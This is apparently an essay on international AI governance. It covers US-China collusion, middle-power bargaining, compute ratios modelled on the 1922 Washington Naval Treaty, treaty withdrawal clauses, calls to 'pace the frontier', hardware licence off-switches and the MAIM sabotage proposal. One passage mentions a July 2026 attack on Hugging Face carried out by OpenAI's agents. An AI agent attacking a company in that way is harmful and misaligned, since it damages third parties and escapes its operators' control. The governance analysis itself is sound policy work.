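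Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers began to collude on nuclear weapons after seeing what newly armed allies did with their independence. The United States and China are still at the earlier stage of spreading their technology to friendly states, through Pax Silica and China's 28 AI partnerships respectively. A serious incident caused by a partner's AI might change that. Nuti's explanation suggests that the two countries would have to feel equally vulnerable to each other before they would cooperate. American officials have less reason to reach an agreement as long as they think they can stay ahead by withholding chips.

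Julia Macdonald, another contributor to Maddux's collection, asks whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. Recent nuclear history gives some reason for doubt. The Quincy Institute writes that Russia and China now undermine counterproliferation sanctions they once supported. Before China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, it had also denounced the treaty as a superpower scheme to keep a nuclear monopoly, so offering a similar scheme to others now would be awkward.

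Other states would have mixed feelings about such a pact. It could end a dangerous race, but as with the two-power ceiling, smaller countries could no longer turn to one leader for help against the other. The Cold War hold-outs that Craig and colleagues describe lost much of that freedom when the Soviet Union collapsed. Smaller countries would need the agreement to replace the protection that rivalry had given them. Changing their obligations might require the consent of both leaders and a majority of the other members, much as the ozone fund needs majorities of both donors and recipients. In an emergency, the leaders could act alone for a few weeks until the others had voted.

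### What middle powers could do

Middle powers have more bargaining power over a halt than over most AI agreements, because the United States and China could start a halt alone but would need the rest of the world to sustain it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but could not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years.

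The plan needs a few countries from the first day because it depends on tracking new chips and withholding the machines that make them. The Netherlands has the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Taiwan, Japan and South Korea supply other parts of the chain that nobody can quickly replace. Under the draft's wording, states like these could claim a seat on the Executive Council. They would do more for other middle powers by asking for a voting rule that protects everyone than by asking for a seat for themselves.

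States that a treaty would restrict could get more for joining if they bargained as a bloc. Verdier shows that the leading states give up less by dealing with each state separately, because each then gets only as much as it needs. Suppose three states need 1, 4 and 4 to join, and each signature is worth 6 to the leading states. In separate deals, the leading states give up 9 in total. If the three sign only together, they can ask for up to 18. The leading states' best response would be to offer one of the three a generous private deal early, so a bloc needs a public commitment that makes leaving it embarrassing.

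**Keeping the power to renew** would avoid the mistake of 1995, when the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. An AI treaty could run for five years at a time and lapse unless both the leading states and a majority of the others renewed it. The leading states would then have to show progress on safety research, sharing existing models and widening the council. But a lapse would be dangerous, and the leading states might gamble that the others would never allow one. It could work better to keep the ban in force if the members failed to renew the treaty, but suspend the leading states' special votes until the members reached a new agreement.

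**Writing regional rules** can give states without the technology some control over the terms. In 1967, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty was ready, Latin American states agreed at Tlatelolco in Mexico City to keep nuclear weapons out of their region. They also wrote a protocol committing the nuclear powers not to use or threaten to use such weapons against them, and all five eventually ratified it. A group of middle powers could likewise agree not to host large training runs without an outside safety audit. In return, they could ask the United States and China to promise not to use AI to attack their power grids and hospitals. The promise would be hard to verify, but breaking it would at least violate a treaty that the leaders had signed.

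Treaties written without the leading states achieve much less. In 2017, a large group of states, frustrated by the lack of disarmament, adopted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. No nuclear-armed state has joined it, though it may add to the moral pressure on those states. A similar ban on superintelligence, if the United States and China did not join, would leave the laboratories in California and China free to continue developing it.

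## Equal limits, fixed ratios and the right to leave

A treaty that sets one limit for every member has no privileged class on paper, but how equal it is in practice depends on what it limits. Suppose state A has 5 units of compute and state B has 1, where one unit is enough for one very large training run at a time. Their negotiators could describe any of these limits as equal treatment:

| Limit | What A has afterwards | What B has afterwards | Who would accept it |
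|---|---|---|---|
| **No training run may use more than 1 unit** | 5 units, enough for five runs at once | 1 unit, enough for one run | A readily. B if it fears A's largest runs |
| **Both freeze their present totals** | 5 units | 1 unit | A readily. B if it expects to fall further behind |
| **Both may have a total of 1 unit** | 1 unit, after losing four-fifths of its stock | 1 unit | B readily. A only if it fears a disaster more than it values its lead |

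The cap on each run stops A from putting all its compute into a single model that B could never match. But A can still test five ideas while B tests one. A's research would be less than five times as fast, because many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one might do research about 1.9 times as fast. That is roughly the square root of 3.5, and by the same rule A would work about 2.2 times as fast as B.

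Whether a freeze is good for B depends on how fast each side's compute would grow without one. If A's compute doubled every year from 5 units and B's tripled from 1, they would have 20 and 9 units after two years, so a freeze at 5 to 1 would hold B back. If B's compute grew by only 50% a year, B would have 2.25 units to A's 20, and the freeze would keep it from falling further behind.

An equal total would force A to switch off or sell chips that its hospitals and businesses use. A might instead propose that each state use at most half a unit for AI research and do what it liked with the rest. An equal limit on research can widen the gap in everything else, because A would have 4.5 units left for other uses and B would have 0.5, a ratio of 9 to 1. Parrack makes a similar calculation with real figures, in which the United States has about nine times China's compute. If China put half of its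 compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about seventeen times as much left to run AI in its economy and armed forces.

### The naval ratio of 1922

Since A will not accept an equal total and B may not accept a freeze, they might settle on a ratio in between. Five naval powers tried this in the Washington Naval Treaty (*Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1922). It limited every capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) to 35,000 tons, but gave the powers different total tonnages.

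| | Total tonnage | Ships of the maximum size | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 525,000 | 15 | Equality with Britain and a lead over Japan |
| **British Empire** | 525,000 | 15 | An end to a race against a richer rival |
| **Japan** | 315,000 | 9 | A smaller American fleet and few new bases near Japan |
| **France** | 175,000 | 5 | No limit on its number of cruisers and submarines |
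| **Italy** | 175,000 | 5 | Equality with France |

The United States did very well out of the Washington Naval Conference. It also got Britain and Japan to end their alliance, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The head of the Japanese delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, still thought Japan would benefit because the Americans would have to cut a fleet that threatened it, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines and Hong Kong. France had demanded 350,000 tons and got half of that.

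Many Japanese officers thought the ratio left their country unable to defend itself. Their planners believed that an American fleet crossing the Pacific would have to be 1.5 times as large as theirs to win. They wanted seven tons for every ten American tons, which would have limited the American advantage to 1.43 to 1. At six tons for every ten, the advantage was 1.67 to 1. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegation and knew that Japan would settle for six, so the American negotiators held out for that ratio. Herbert Yardley, who had run the codebreaking office, revealed this in a 1931 book that sold well in Japan.

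Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had seen American industry and thought Japan would lose a race to build warships. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* quotes him as saying, "It is a treaty to restrict the other parties." He was right about American industry. In 1940 Congress authorised expanding the US Navy by about 70 percent in a single law.

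But Yamamoto's side lost the argument at home. Prime Minister Hamaguchi accepted further limits at a conference in London in 1930, and a nationalist shot him later that year. In 1934 Japan asked for the same ceiling as Britain and the United States, but both refused. Japan gave notice on 29 December, which Time said the whole world had long expected. The treaty ended for all five powers two years later, on 31 December 1936. By then Japanese designers had been working for about two years on the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's maximum size, and construction began in 1937.

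The Washington treaty shows that rivals can agree on an unequal ratio and largely keep to it for more than a decade. Capital ships were easy to count, though, and the powers soon began competing in heavy cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. States that limited AI training would likewise probably put more effort into better algorithms, or into running more copies of the models they had.

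Japan left only partly because it resented the ratio. Its army had seized Manchuria in 1931, and a government set on conquest might have abandoned any naval limit. But the ratio gave opponents of cooperation a simple grievance, since anyone could see that Japan's allowance was three-fifths of America's. A treaty that gave China one unit of compute for every five American ones would be just as easy to attack in Beijing, even if the gap would be wider without the treaty. A Chinese government could more easily defend a ratio that narrowed on agreed dates, say from 5:1 to 3:1 over six years. The United States would then want each step to depend on China's record with the inspectors.

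### Leaving as protection and as a threat

A right to leave protects a state against abuse, but it also makes the agreement less reassuring to the other members. Even an equal right can give one side more power. Suppose an agreement is worth 4 each to states A and B. If it collapsed, A would get 3 in the race that followed and B only 1, because A has more AI chips. A would lose 1 by leaving, but B would lose 3. A can therefore threaten to leave unless B concedes something else, such as tariffs, and B does better to concede anything worth less than 3. The same threat from B could win at most 1 from A. A long notice period reduces A's leverage because B has time to prepare and would lose less if A left.

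Drafters could leave out a withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state then has no right to withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. But no court could keep a great power in an AI agreement. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a state with too little freedom to leave becomes more likely to violate the agreement, and an open departure is less dangerous to the other members than secret cheating.

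The main nuclear treaties all have such a clause:

| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968)** | 25 years, then unlimited from 1995 | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| **Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972)** | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| **START (1991)** | 15 years, renewable for five at a time | Six months | It expired in 2009 |
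| **New START (2010)** | 10 years, renewable for up to five | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |

All four treaties let a state leave if "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its "supreme interests". The departing state has to name the events, but it decides for itself whether they are serious enough. The Washington treaty did not require a reason, but it required two years' notice and a conference of all the powers within a year of the notice.

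The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles so that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could hope to escape retaliation. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw. He said the treaty kept the country from protecting itself against missile attacks by terrorists and "rogue states", and did not accuse Russia of breaking it. The United States followed the treaty's withdrawal clause exactly, but Russia still lost a limit it had relied on for thirty years. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. The withdrawal did not end cooperation between the two countries, which had signed another arms reduction treaty only weeks before it took effect. But in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a range of new nuclear weapons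 as a response to the withdrawal.

In March 1993, after inspectors asked to see two undeclared sites, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, blaming American hostility and an IAEA resolution, and claimed that it had to wait only one more day because of the earlier notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Many members still do not accept that its withdrawal was valid.

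A member of an AI agreement could copy North Korea by building up its data centres under the treaty's protection and then withdrawing. The treaty could require a departing state to return any chips it had received as a member or keep them under inspection. Some governments have suggested similar rules for nuclear equipment. A determined state might ignore the requirement, but other members would then have clear grounds to stop selling it chips and parts.

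Russia suspended New START, although the treaty had no provision for suspension. Russia stopped allowing inspections but said it would stay within the limits on warheads, which the United States could no longer check on the ground. An AI agreement should state how long a member may refuse inspectors before the others can treat it as having left.

### A limit with an end date

Most withdrawal clauses deal with a state that wants to leave early. Few treaties address how their members should decide that the danger has passed. Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, surveyed eight international regimes on weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty. (His summary has some errors. For example, he gives six months for notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and places Japan's exit from the naval treaty at the end of a 24-year period, although the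 treaty lasted less than fifteen years.)

The gap matters more for AI, because a permanent limit would also give up medical and economic benefits, and because a state that can keep the limit in place can preserve its lead. Finke judges the possible conditions for relaxing a limit by four standards, in this order of importance:

- **Accuracy:** the condition is met only when developers can proceed safely, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it.
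- **Sovereignty:** states keep enough freedom to change course if their view of the risks changes.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can see whether the condition has been met.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Six of the seven options that Finke rates do badly on at least one of these criteria. A fixed date is easy to check but doesn't depend on the level of risk, and companies can prepare for a burst of training the day after it. A council of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments might disagree with it about how much danger to accept. If members waited for a period without AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an incident. If they waited for a joint international project, any state whose participation was essential could keep the limit in force by staying out. The seventh option, writing the conditions later,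 gets no low rating, but Finke does not rate it for accuracy or verifiability.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit. During this time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any member could also leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

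Finke's proposal assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed the agreement, but that some outsiders still have a limited ability to develop frontier AI. The agreement limits training compute, as the MIRI draft does. No member can switch off another's AI, for instance through rules built into its chips, so states comply mainly to protect their reputations. The proposal also assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, and that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke supports the assumption about fear by noting that leading AI figures in both countries have signed a statement comparing the two risks, and that governments willing to negotiate a limit would probably agree with them. His argument is reasonable, but neither Washington nor Beijing showed that level of fear in 2026.

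The five-year term also favors any state that wants the limit to end. If an extension needs everyone's consent, a state that expects to win an unrestricted race can refuse every proposed condition and wait for the limit to expire. If the limit continued by default, a state that benefits from the freeze could stall in the same way. Members could reduce both problems by letting the limit rise by a modest, fixed amount each year after the deadline until they agree, so that no state could get a sudden end or a permanent freeze by refusing to negotiate.

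#### Are four months enough?

Finke bases the notice period on how fast an outsider could build a large data centre, so that members can leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction so far took about four months, while the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt site, among the largest, allows twelve. Four months is a fairly short notice period for a treaty, since more than two-thirds of a sample of 86 agreements require longer.

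A four-month notice period may still be too long for members to leave before an outsider can start training. Suppose the outsider takes four months to build its site, and the members need one month to discover it and another to decide to leave. Their notice then runs out six months after construction began, two months after the outsider could have started training. If the outsider takes twelve months to build, the members are free six months before it can start. To be sure of leaving in time in the faster case, they would need a notice period of no more than two months.

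But a shorter notice period makes it easier for one member to surprise another. A departing member could start training without building anything new, because it already has thousands of chips serving customers and could switch them over on the day its notice ran out. Four months might be too short for the other members to check their defences, try to change its mind and prepare training runs of their own.

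A single notice period cannot easily serve both purposes. It would be better to raise the limit for all members at once if an independent body confirmed an outsider's progress. No member would then have to leave, so withdrawal could require longer notice, perhaps a year. Inspectors who tracked chip sales might discover the outsider's plans before it started building. Finke assumes members have no reliable way to do this, but acknowledges that large-scale compute monitoring could provide one.

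### The calls for a coordinated pace

No government had proposed a general limit on frontier training by November 2026. In July, however, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

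The signatories did not ask for a slowdown yet. They also disagreed about how useful the tools would be, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

Anthropic's chief executive went further two months later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models, though without stopping training. He cited the growing role of AI in building its own successors and the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. His plan asks governments for help at three points:

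- **Evaluators inside the companies:** governments should require every frontier developer to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic has promised this already.
- **Coordination among democracies:** companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Competition law may forbid this, so they need government support.
- **Coordination with rivals:** democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

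In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined American legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves. He also repeated that the United States should seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX endorsed the September essay, but Trump did not. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he opposed slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". China objected that the slowdown would preserve an American lead. The state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in technology (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

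Critics in the United States make a similar charge about Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented. Several of the company's rivals also backed the plan, which they would be unlikely to do if it mainly helped Anthropic. But the plan may benefit all of these companies at the expense of newcomers, so governments have reason to consult smaller developers about any limit.

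The charge is stronger between countries, and its strength depends on the kind of limit they adopt. Suppose country A is seven months ahead of country B. Under a speed limit that halves everyone's rate of progress, B needs fourteen months to reach A's present level, and A has advanced further by then. Under a ceiling at A's present level, A has to wait, and B catches up in about seven months. A will prefer the speed limit and B the ceiling, even though each rule is the same for both.

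Amodei's plan is much closer to a speed limit. He says the United States could pace AI development without losing its lead, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to restrict chip sales to China and stop its companies from copying American models. Parrack argues that the United States could limit its research compute to twice China's, use the rest for safety and security, and still widen its lead. He means this to reassure Americans, but a Chinese official could use it as evidence for the charge.

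A slower American industry might still help China in some ways, but it would also slow China down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies learn from American models and might steal American methods, so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. If that is right, the United States could start by limiting only its own companies. This would impose nothing on anyone else, so foreign governments would have little reason to complain.

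An agreement with China would need more than this. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express criticises Amodei for modelling an AI speed limit on the Soviet–American missile limits, because satellites could count missiles but nobody outside a data centre can measure how fast an AI system is improving. Evaluators inside the companies might be able to measure it, but China would have to admit them to its own laboratories and risk spying. It has little reason to do so for a rule that keeps it behind while the United States tightens its chip controls.

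China might sign such an agreement anyway if it feared an accident enough. It would then want the shortest notice period it could get, so that it could leave quickly if it came to see the agreement as a trap, and the United States would be less sure that China would stay. In return for a longer commitment, American negotiators could offer a ceiling that China is allowed to catch up to, or a ratio that narrows over time. The United States would then give up part of its lead, which Amodei and Trump both want to keep.

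## Vetoes and off-switches over each other's AI

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie discuss a mutual veto, which in its simplest form would let each bloc disable much of the other's AI compute. China would then have less to fear from an American lead, and the United States would have less to fear from Chinese cheating. Aarne and Petrie don't expect governments to use this power often. The aim is to give states that are behind enough leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. A mutual veto deliberately gives states control over one another, whereas in most arrangements such control is a side effect or a drafting fault.

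### How the switch would work

The veto relies on the sealed chips that some researchers propose for inspection. Each sealed case holds an AI chip and a second processor, called the guarantee processor, which can block work because all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through it. If someone opens the case, sensors trigger a mechanism that wipes the chip's secret keys and can also blow tiny fuses to ruin the chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

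The off-switch is an operating licence, a digitally signed permission with an expiry date. The chip works until that date and then stops unless it receives a new licence, so a foreign government can switch it off by not signing a new one. This is more reliable than sending a "stop" signal, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the signal, but cannot forge the signature on a new licence.

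Shorter licences make the switch work faster. If licences last 90 days and their renewal dates are spread evenly, a government that stopped signing would disable a third of its rival's chips in 30 days and all of them in 90. That would leave time to clear up a misunderstanding. With one-day licences, every chip would stop within a day. This would halt a dangerous training run sooner, but it would also make the switch much more useful in a surprise attack.

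A narrower veto could apply only to training runs that go beyond existing models, or to large new deployments. Hospitals could then keep using the models they had. Aarne and Petrie think this would be harder to build, since the hardware would have to detect which work needed approval.

In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues expected the necessary security and verification methods to take several years to develop. Chips already in use would not have the switch, and the leader could train on its old chips while new ones came into use. If the world's compute doubled every year, every new chip had a switch and nobody retired old chips, half of all compute would have a switch after one year and seven-eighths after three.

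### Checks, fixed rules and licences

The same hardware can support agreements that hand over very different amounts of power.

| | Verification only | Enforced rules | Operating licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the chips do** | Prove claims about their work | Refuse work that breaks the rules | Stop when the licence expires |
| **Who decides** | The owner chooses whether to provide proof | Members sign any change to the rules | Whoever signs the licences |
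| **Main danger** | A sudden return to racing | A flaw that frees only one side's chips | Blackmail |

A verification-only agreement gives governments no new way to stop each other's work. A state that refuses to provide proof may lose its chip supplies or face other penalties, but its chips keep running. Under enforced rules, chips fitted with an enforcement device might block the training of a model above an agreed size unless it passed a safety test. New rules would take effect on the chips only if all members, or a large majority, had signed them. A member could still leave by making chips without the device, but this would take long enough for the others to notice.

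Fixed rules bind every user in the same way, while a licence lets the signer single out one country or company. A rival that can refuse a state a licence without giving a reason therefore has control over that state. Fixed rules need not give a rival this control if nobody can change them without the state's signature. But such rules can cover only what a chip can detect, and a model that looks for weaknesses in a computer system may do the same calculations whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them.

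Enforced rules may also be less stable than verification alone. In Aarne and Petrie's model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a state and winning an unrestrained race is worth *W*. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, which happens in a race with probability *d*. If the state that cheats first would win with probability *p*, provided there is no catastrophe, it does better to keep the agreement when

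*W*(1 − *d*)*p* < 1

With *W* at 1.5 and *d* at 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as *p* is below 74 percent. Under verification alone, the other side can start racing as soon as it detects a breach, so *p* might be only a little above one half. Under enforced rules, a state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions could race while its rival's chips were still restricted, and could refuse to sign any change that would free those chips. If that advantage raised *p* to 80 percent, cheating would be worth 1.08 and the agreement would fail.

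These results depend heavily on how much governments want to win. If *W* is 2, *p* must stay below 56 percent. A president who thinks that "whoever wins AI wins" may well value victory that highly. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the original limit of 74 percent would fall to 68 percent.

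### What leaders and laggards want from each other

A mutual veto is one form of what Aarne and Petrie call a balance-of-power guarantee, which stops any state from getting too far ahead in AI. Caps on compute or a duty to share leading models could serve the same purpose. A sovereignty guarantee instead lets the leader keep advancing but commits it not to use its AI to threaten others' security. The leader might promise not to develop missile defences that would make a rival's nuclear weapons useless, similar to the limits the ABM Treaty once placed on such defences.

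Leading states prefer sovereignty guarantees because they can keep most of the benefits of being ahead, but lagging states have reason to distrust them. Suppose two states start level, and one's technological strength doubles every year while the other's grows by half. After five years the first is about 4.2 times as strong. If it then invents a weapon that the two states did not foresee when they agreed to the guarantee, the other has to object from a much weaker position. The slower state would do better to demand a balance-of-power guarantee at the start, while its army and economy still give it bargaining power.

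Sovereignty guarantees are also hard to check. Governments can list the missile defences they know about, but inspectors would need to monitor a country's entire research system to rule out unknown ones. And a promise to respect nuclear deterrents offers little to Indonesia, which has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally. Aarne and Petrie describe a broader version, in which the leader would not deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons that could threaten others. This would protect more countries, but inspectors would have to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and many systems can serve as both.

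An off-switch would be better for the laggard than a promise, and would become more valuable as the leader came to depend more on AI, which is also why the leader would be reluctant to grant it. In the model, there is one case in which the leader might agree. A state with an 80 percent chance of winning a prize worth 1.5 would still prefer an equal agreement if it put the chance of catastrophe in a race above about 17 percent. If its estimate was lower, the laggard would have to offer other concessions to make up the difference.

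### How many governments should hold the switch?

Suppose each government with an off-switch has a 5 percent chance of abusing it in any year, independently of the others. The probability of a year without abuse is about 90 percent with two holders (0.95<sup>2</sup>) and about 60 percent with ten (0.95<sup>10</sup>). If each state can act alone, giving more of them a switch makes abuse more likely, even though it may seem fairer.

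Now suppose that at least seven of the ten must agree. The chance that seven or more want to abuse the switch in the same year is

Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.05<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.95<sup>10 − *k*</sup>, for *k* from 7 to 10

which is about 1 in 12 million. But governments have allies and respond to the same events. Suppose that one year in twenty brings a crisis in which each government has a 50 percent chance of wanting to abuse the switch, and that this chance is about 2.6 percent in other years. Each government's average is still 5 percent, but the chance that seven want to do so together rises about 100,000-fold. If seven of the ten always follow one leader, the vote offers no more protection than letting the leader decide alone.

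| Who can switch off a state's chips | Chance of abuse in a year |
|---|---|
| Either of two governments | 10 percent |
| Any one of ten | 40 percent |
| Any seven of ten, acting independently | 0.000008 percent |
| Any seven of ten, with shared crises | 0.9 percent |
| Seven of ten that follow one leader | 5 percent |

Designers would require seven of ten governments to agree to a shutdown by making each licence need four signatures. If six governments refused to sign, the other four could keep the chips running. The seven-vote threshold also makes it harder to stop something dangerous. If each government had an independent 80 percent chance of recognising a real emergency, at least seven would recognise it only 88 percent of the time. A state with four reliable votes, including its own, could always keep its chips running.

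The United States and China could probably each find three such allies, so the rule would remove the leverage the veto is meant to provide. One of Aarne and Petrie's safeguards would have the same effect. They suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so all of them would have to agree to disable a chip. If both rivals were among those states, each could license its own chips. This would protect well against abuse, but neither state would have a veto over the other.

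Changing the rules that chips enforce raises a similar difficulty. Each version of the rules might expire after three months, so that owners had to install the next. If every member had to sign the new version, one government could shut down everybody's chips by refusing. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the old rules. But with only three members, two could still threaten to withhold an extension unless the third gave them something. If a single signature were enough to extend the rules, a state could agree to stricter ones while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres.

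Members could instead pass new rules by a weighted vote, but the major powers would each want enough votes to block a rule aimed at them. If seven votes out of ten can pass a rule, a state needs four to block it. (Aarne and Petrie's formula gives three, which is one too few.)

A better protection is a baseline of uses that chips always allow, even without a current licence. Chips might always be allowed to run in small groups, or to run models that the members had already approved as safe. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a "bill of rights". It would make blackmail less effective, because a hospital could keep using its approved model. However, the members could not reliably correct the baseline after the chips were sold, so any loophole would remain, and a model that later proved dangerous would stay approved.

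Aarne and Petrie also want governments to use the system only for real threats to international security, write protections into national law and keep enforcement off personal devices. The limit on devices is easy to check. The promise to act only on real threats is much weaker, because governments disagree about what threatens security and, as with Fable 5, outsiders may be unable to check the reason they are given.

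### Threatening sabotage instead

Rivals can threaten each other's AI without putting switches in chips, because each can hack or bomb the other's data centres. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence based on this threat. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Aarne and Petrie describe their chip veto as a less explosive version of MAIM.

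*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal, arguing that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons that made nuclear deterrence useless. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The main red line would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and might turn a small lead into a decisive one. Rivals would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks. Meanwhile, governments would discuss their red lines and develop ways to verify compliance.

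Critics doubt that rivals could see this line being crossed. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that AI takes over research gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to act, and fully automated research would leave little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years to respond, and that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. But a laboratory can hand more of its research to AI without outsiders noticing, while everyone would notice if the grid went down.

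MIRI also expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. If a model is damaged, developers can restart from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses about as much by stopping its programme as by having it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop.

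The threat of sabotage may not deter a state from trying to build superintelligence, even if the sabotage would probably work. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the state, the attempt costs 5 and sabotage would defeat it 90 percent of the time. Trying has an expected value of 10 − 5 = 5, and stopping is worth 0, so the state tries. Sabotage deters it only if the sabotage is more than 95 percent likely to succeed or the saboteurs threaten further harm. MIRI thinks they would have to threaten targets outside the AI programme, which would make war more likely.

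Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even when it fails to deter. Attacks would slow the rival, force it to spend money on defence and show whether it meant to continue whatever the consequences. They may be right, but a policy that works by repeated attacks is much more dangerous than one that works by threats alone.

Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which rests on a clear red line and reliable retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja say the comparison is misplaced because MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance, which works even if nobody knows who did it. They are right that an anonymous attack can still do the damage, but early attacks are also supposed to warn the rival, and they fail to do that if its government blames its own engineers for a failed training run.

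MIRI finds the plan for inspections circular too. The threat of sabotage is meant to make states accept inspectors, but the threat depends on a red line that states can't monitor until inspectors arrive. Spies could fill part of this gap, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect. It is less clear that sabotage would make states accept inspectors. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites.

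The danger could also grow as companies improve their security. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid defences that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. A state could perhaps protect its models from thieves while leaving its data centres open to attack from the air, but few governments would willingly keep their most valuable industry vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. This is a fair reply to critics who offer no other way to avoid the race, but MIRI proposes earlier red lines, on making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, which rivals could monitor more easily.

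### Assurance without a rival's hand on the switch

The best argument for a mutual veto is that rivals have no higher authority to enforce their promises. Inspectors can report a forbidden training run, but a veto can stop it. Unlike sabotage, withholding a licence does no lasting damage, and the affected state knows who did it and how to reverse it. If the United States and China believed that the alternative was an attack on their data centres, both might reasonably prefer off-switches.

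But a state can also use a veto, like a threat to leave a treaty, to press demands unrelated to safety, and here the laggard may have the advantage. If the leading state would lose 30 from a full shutdown and the laggard 10, the laggard could ask for lower tariffs or concessions over Taiwan as well as a safety test. Its threat is only partly credible, since the leader could retaliate and leave both countries' chips idle. In 1946, governments argued over a similar danger of deadlock from vetoes in atomic control.

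A veto could also encourage a state to strike first. A government that expects its rival to stop signing knows when its chips will fail, and it may use them for a cyberattack before then. It could also build a secret reserve of chips without switches, which would defeat the purpose of the agreement.

Rivals may not need such a veto to reassure each other. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which an owner locks its own chips to a set of rules for a fixed time and proves to others that it has done so. The owner cannot remove the lock early, and no foreign government can tighten it. The United States and China could take turns locking a tenth of their chips at a time, so that neither risked much by going first. Each would promise to renew its locks well before they expired, so the other would have warning if it did not. Neither could use the locks to blackmail the other,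 but both would still need to search for unlocked chips, and China would gain no leverage to obtain American technology.

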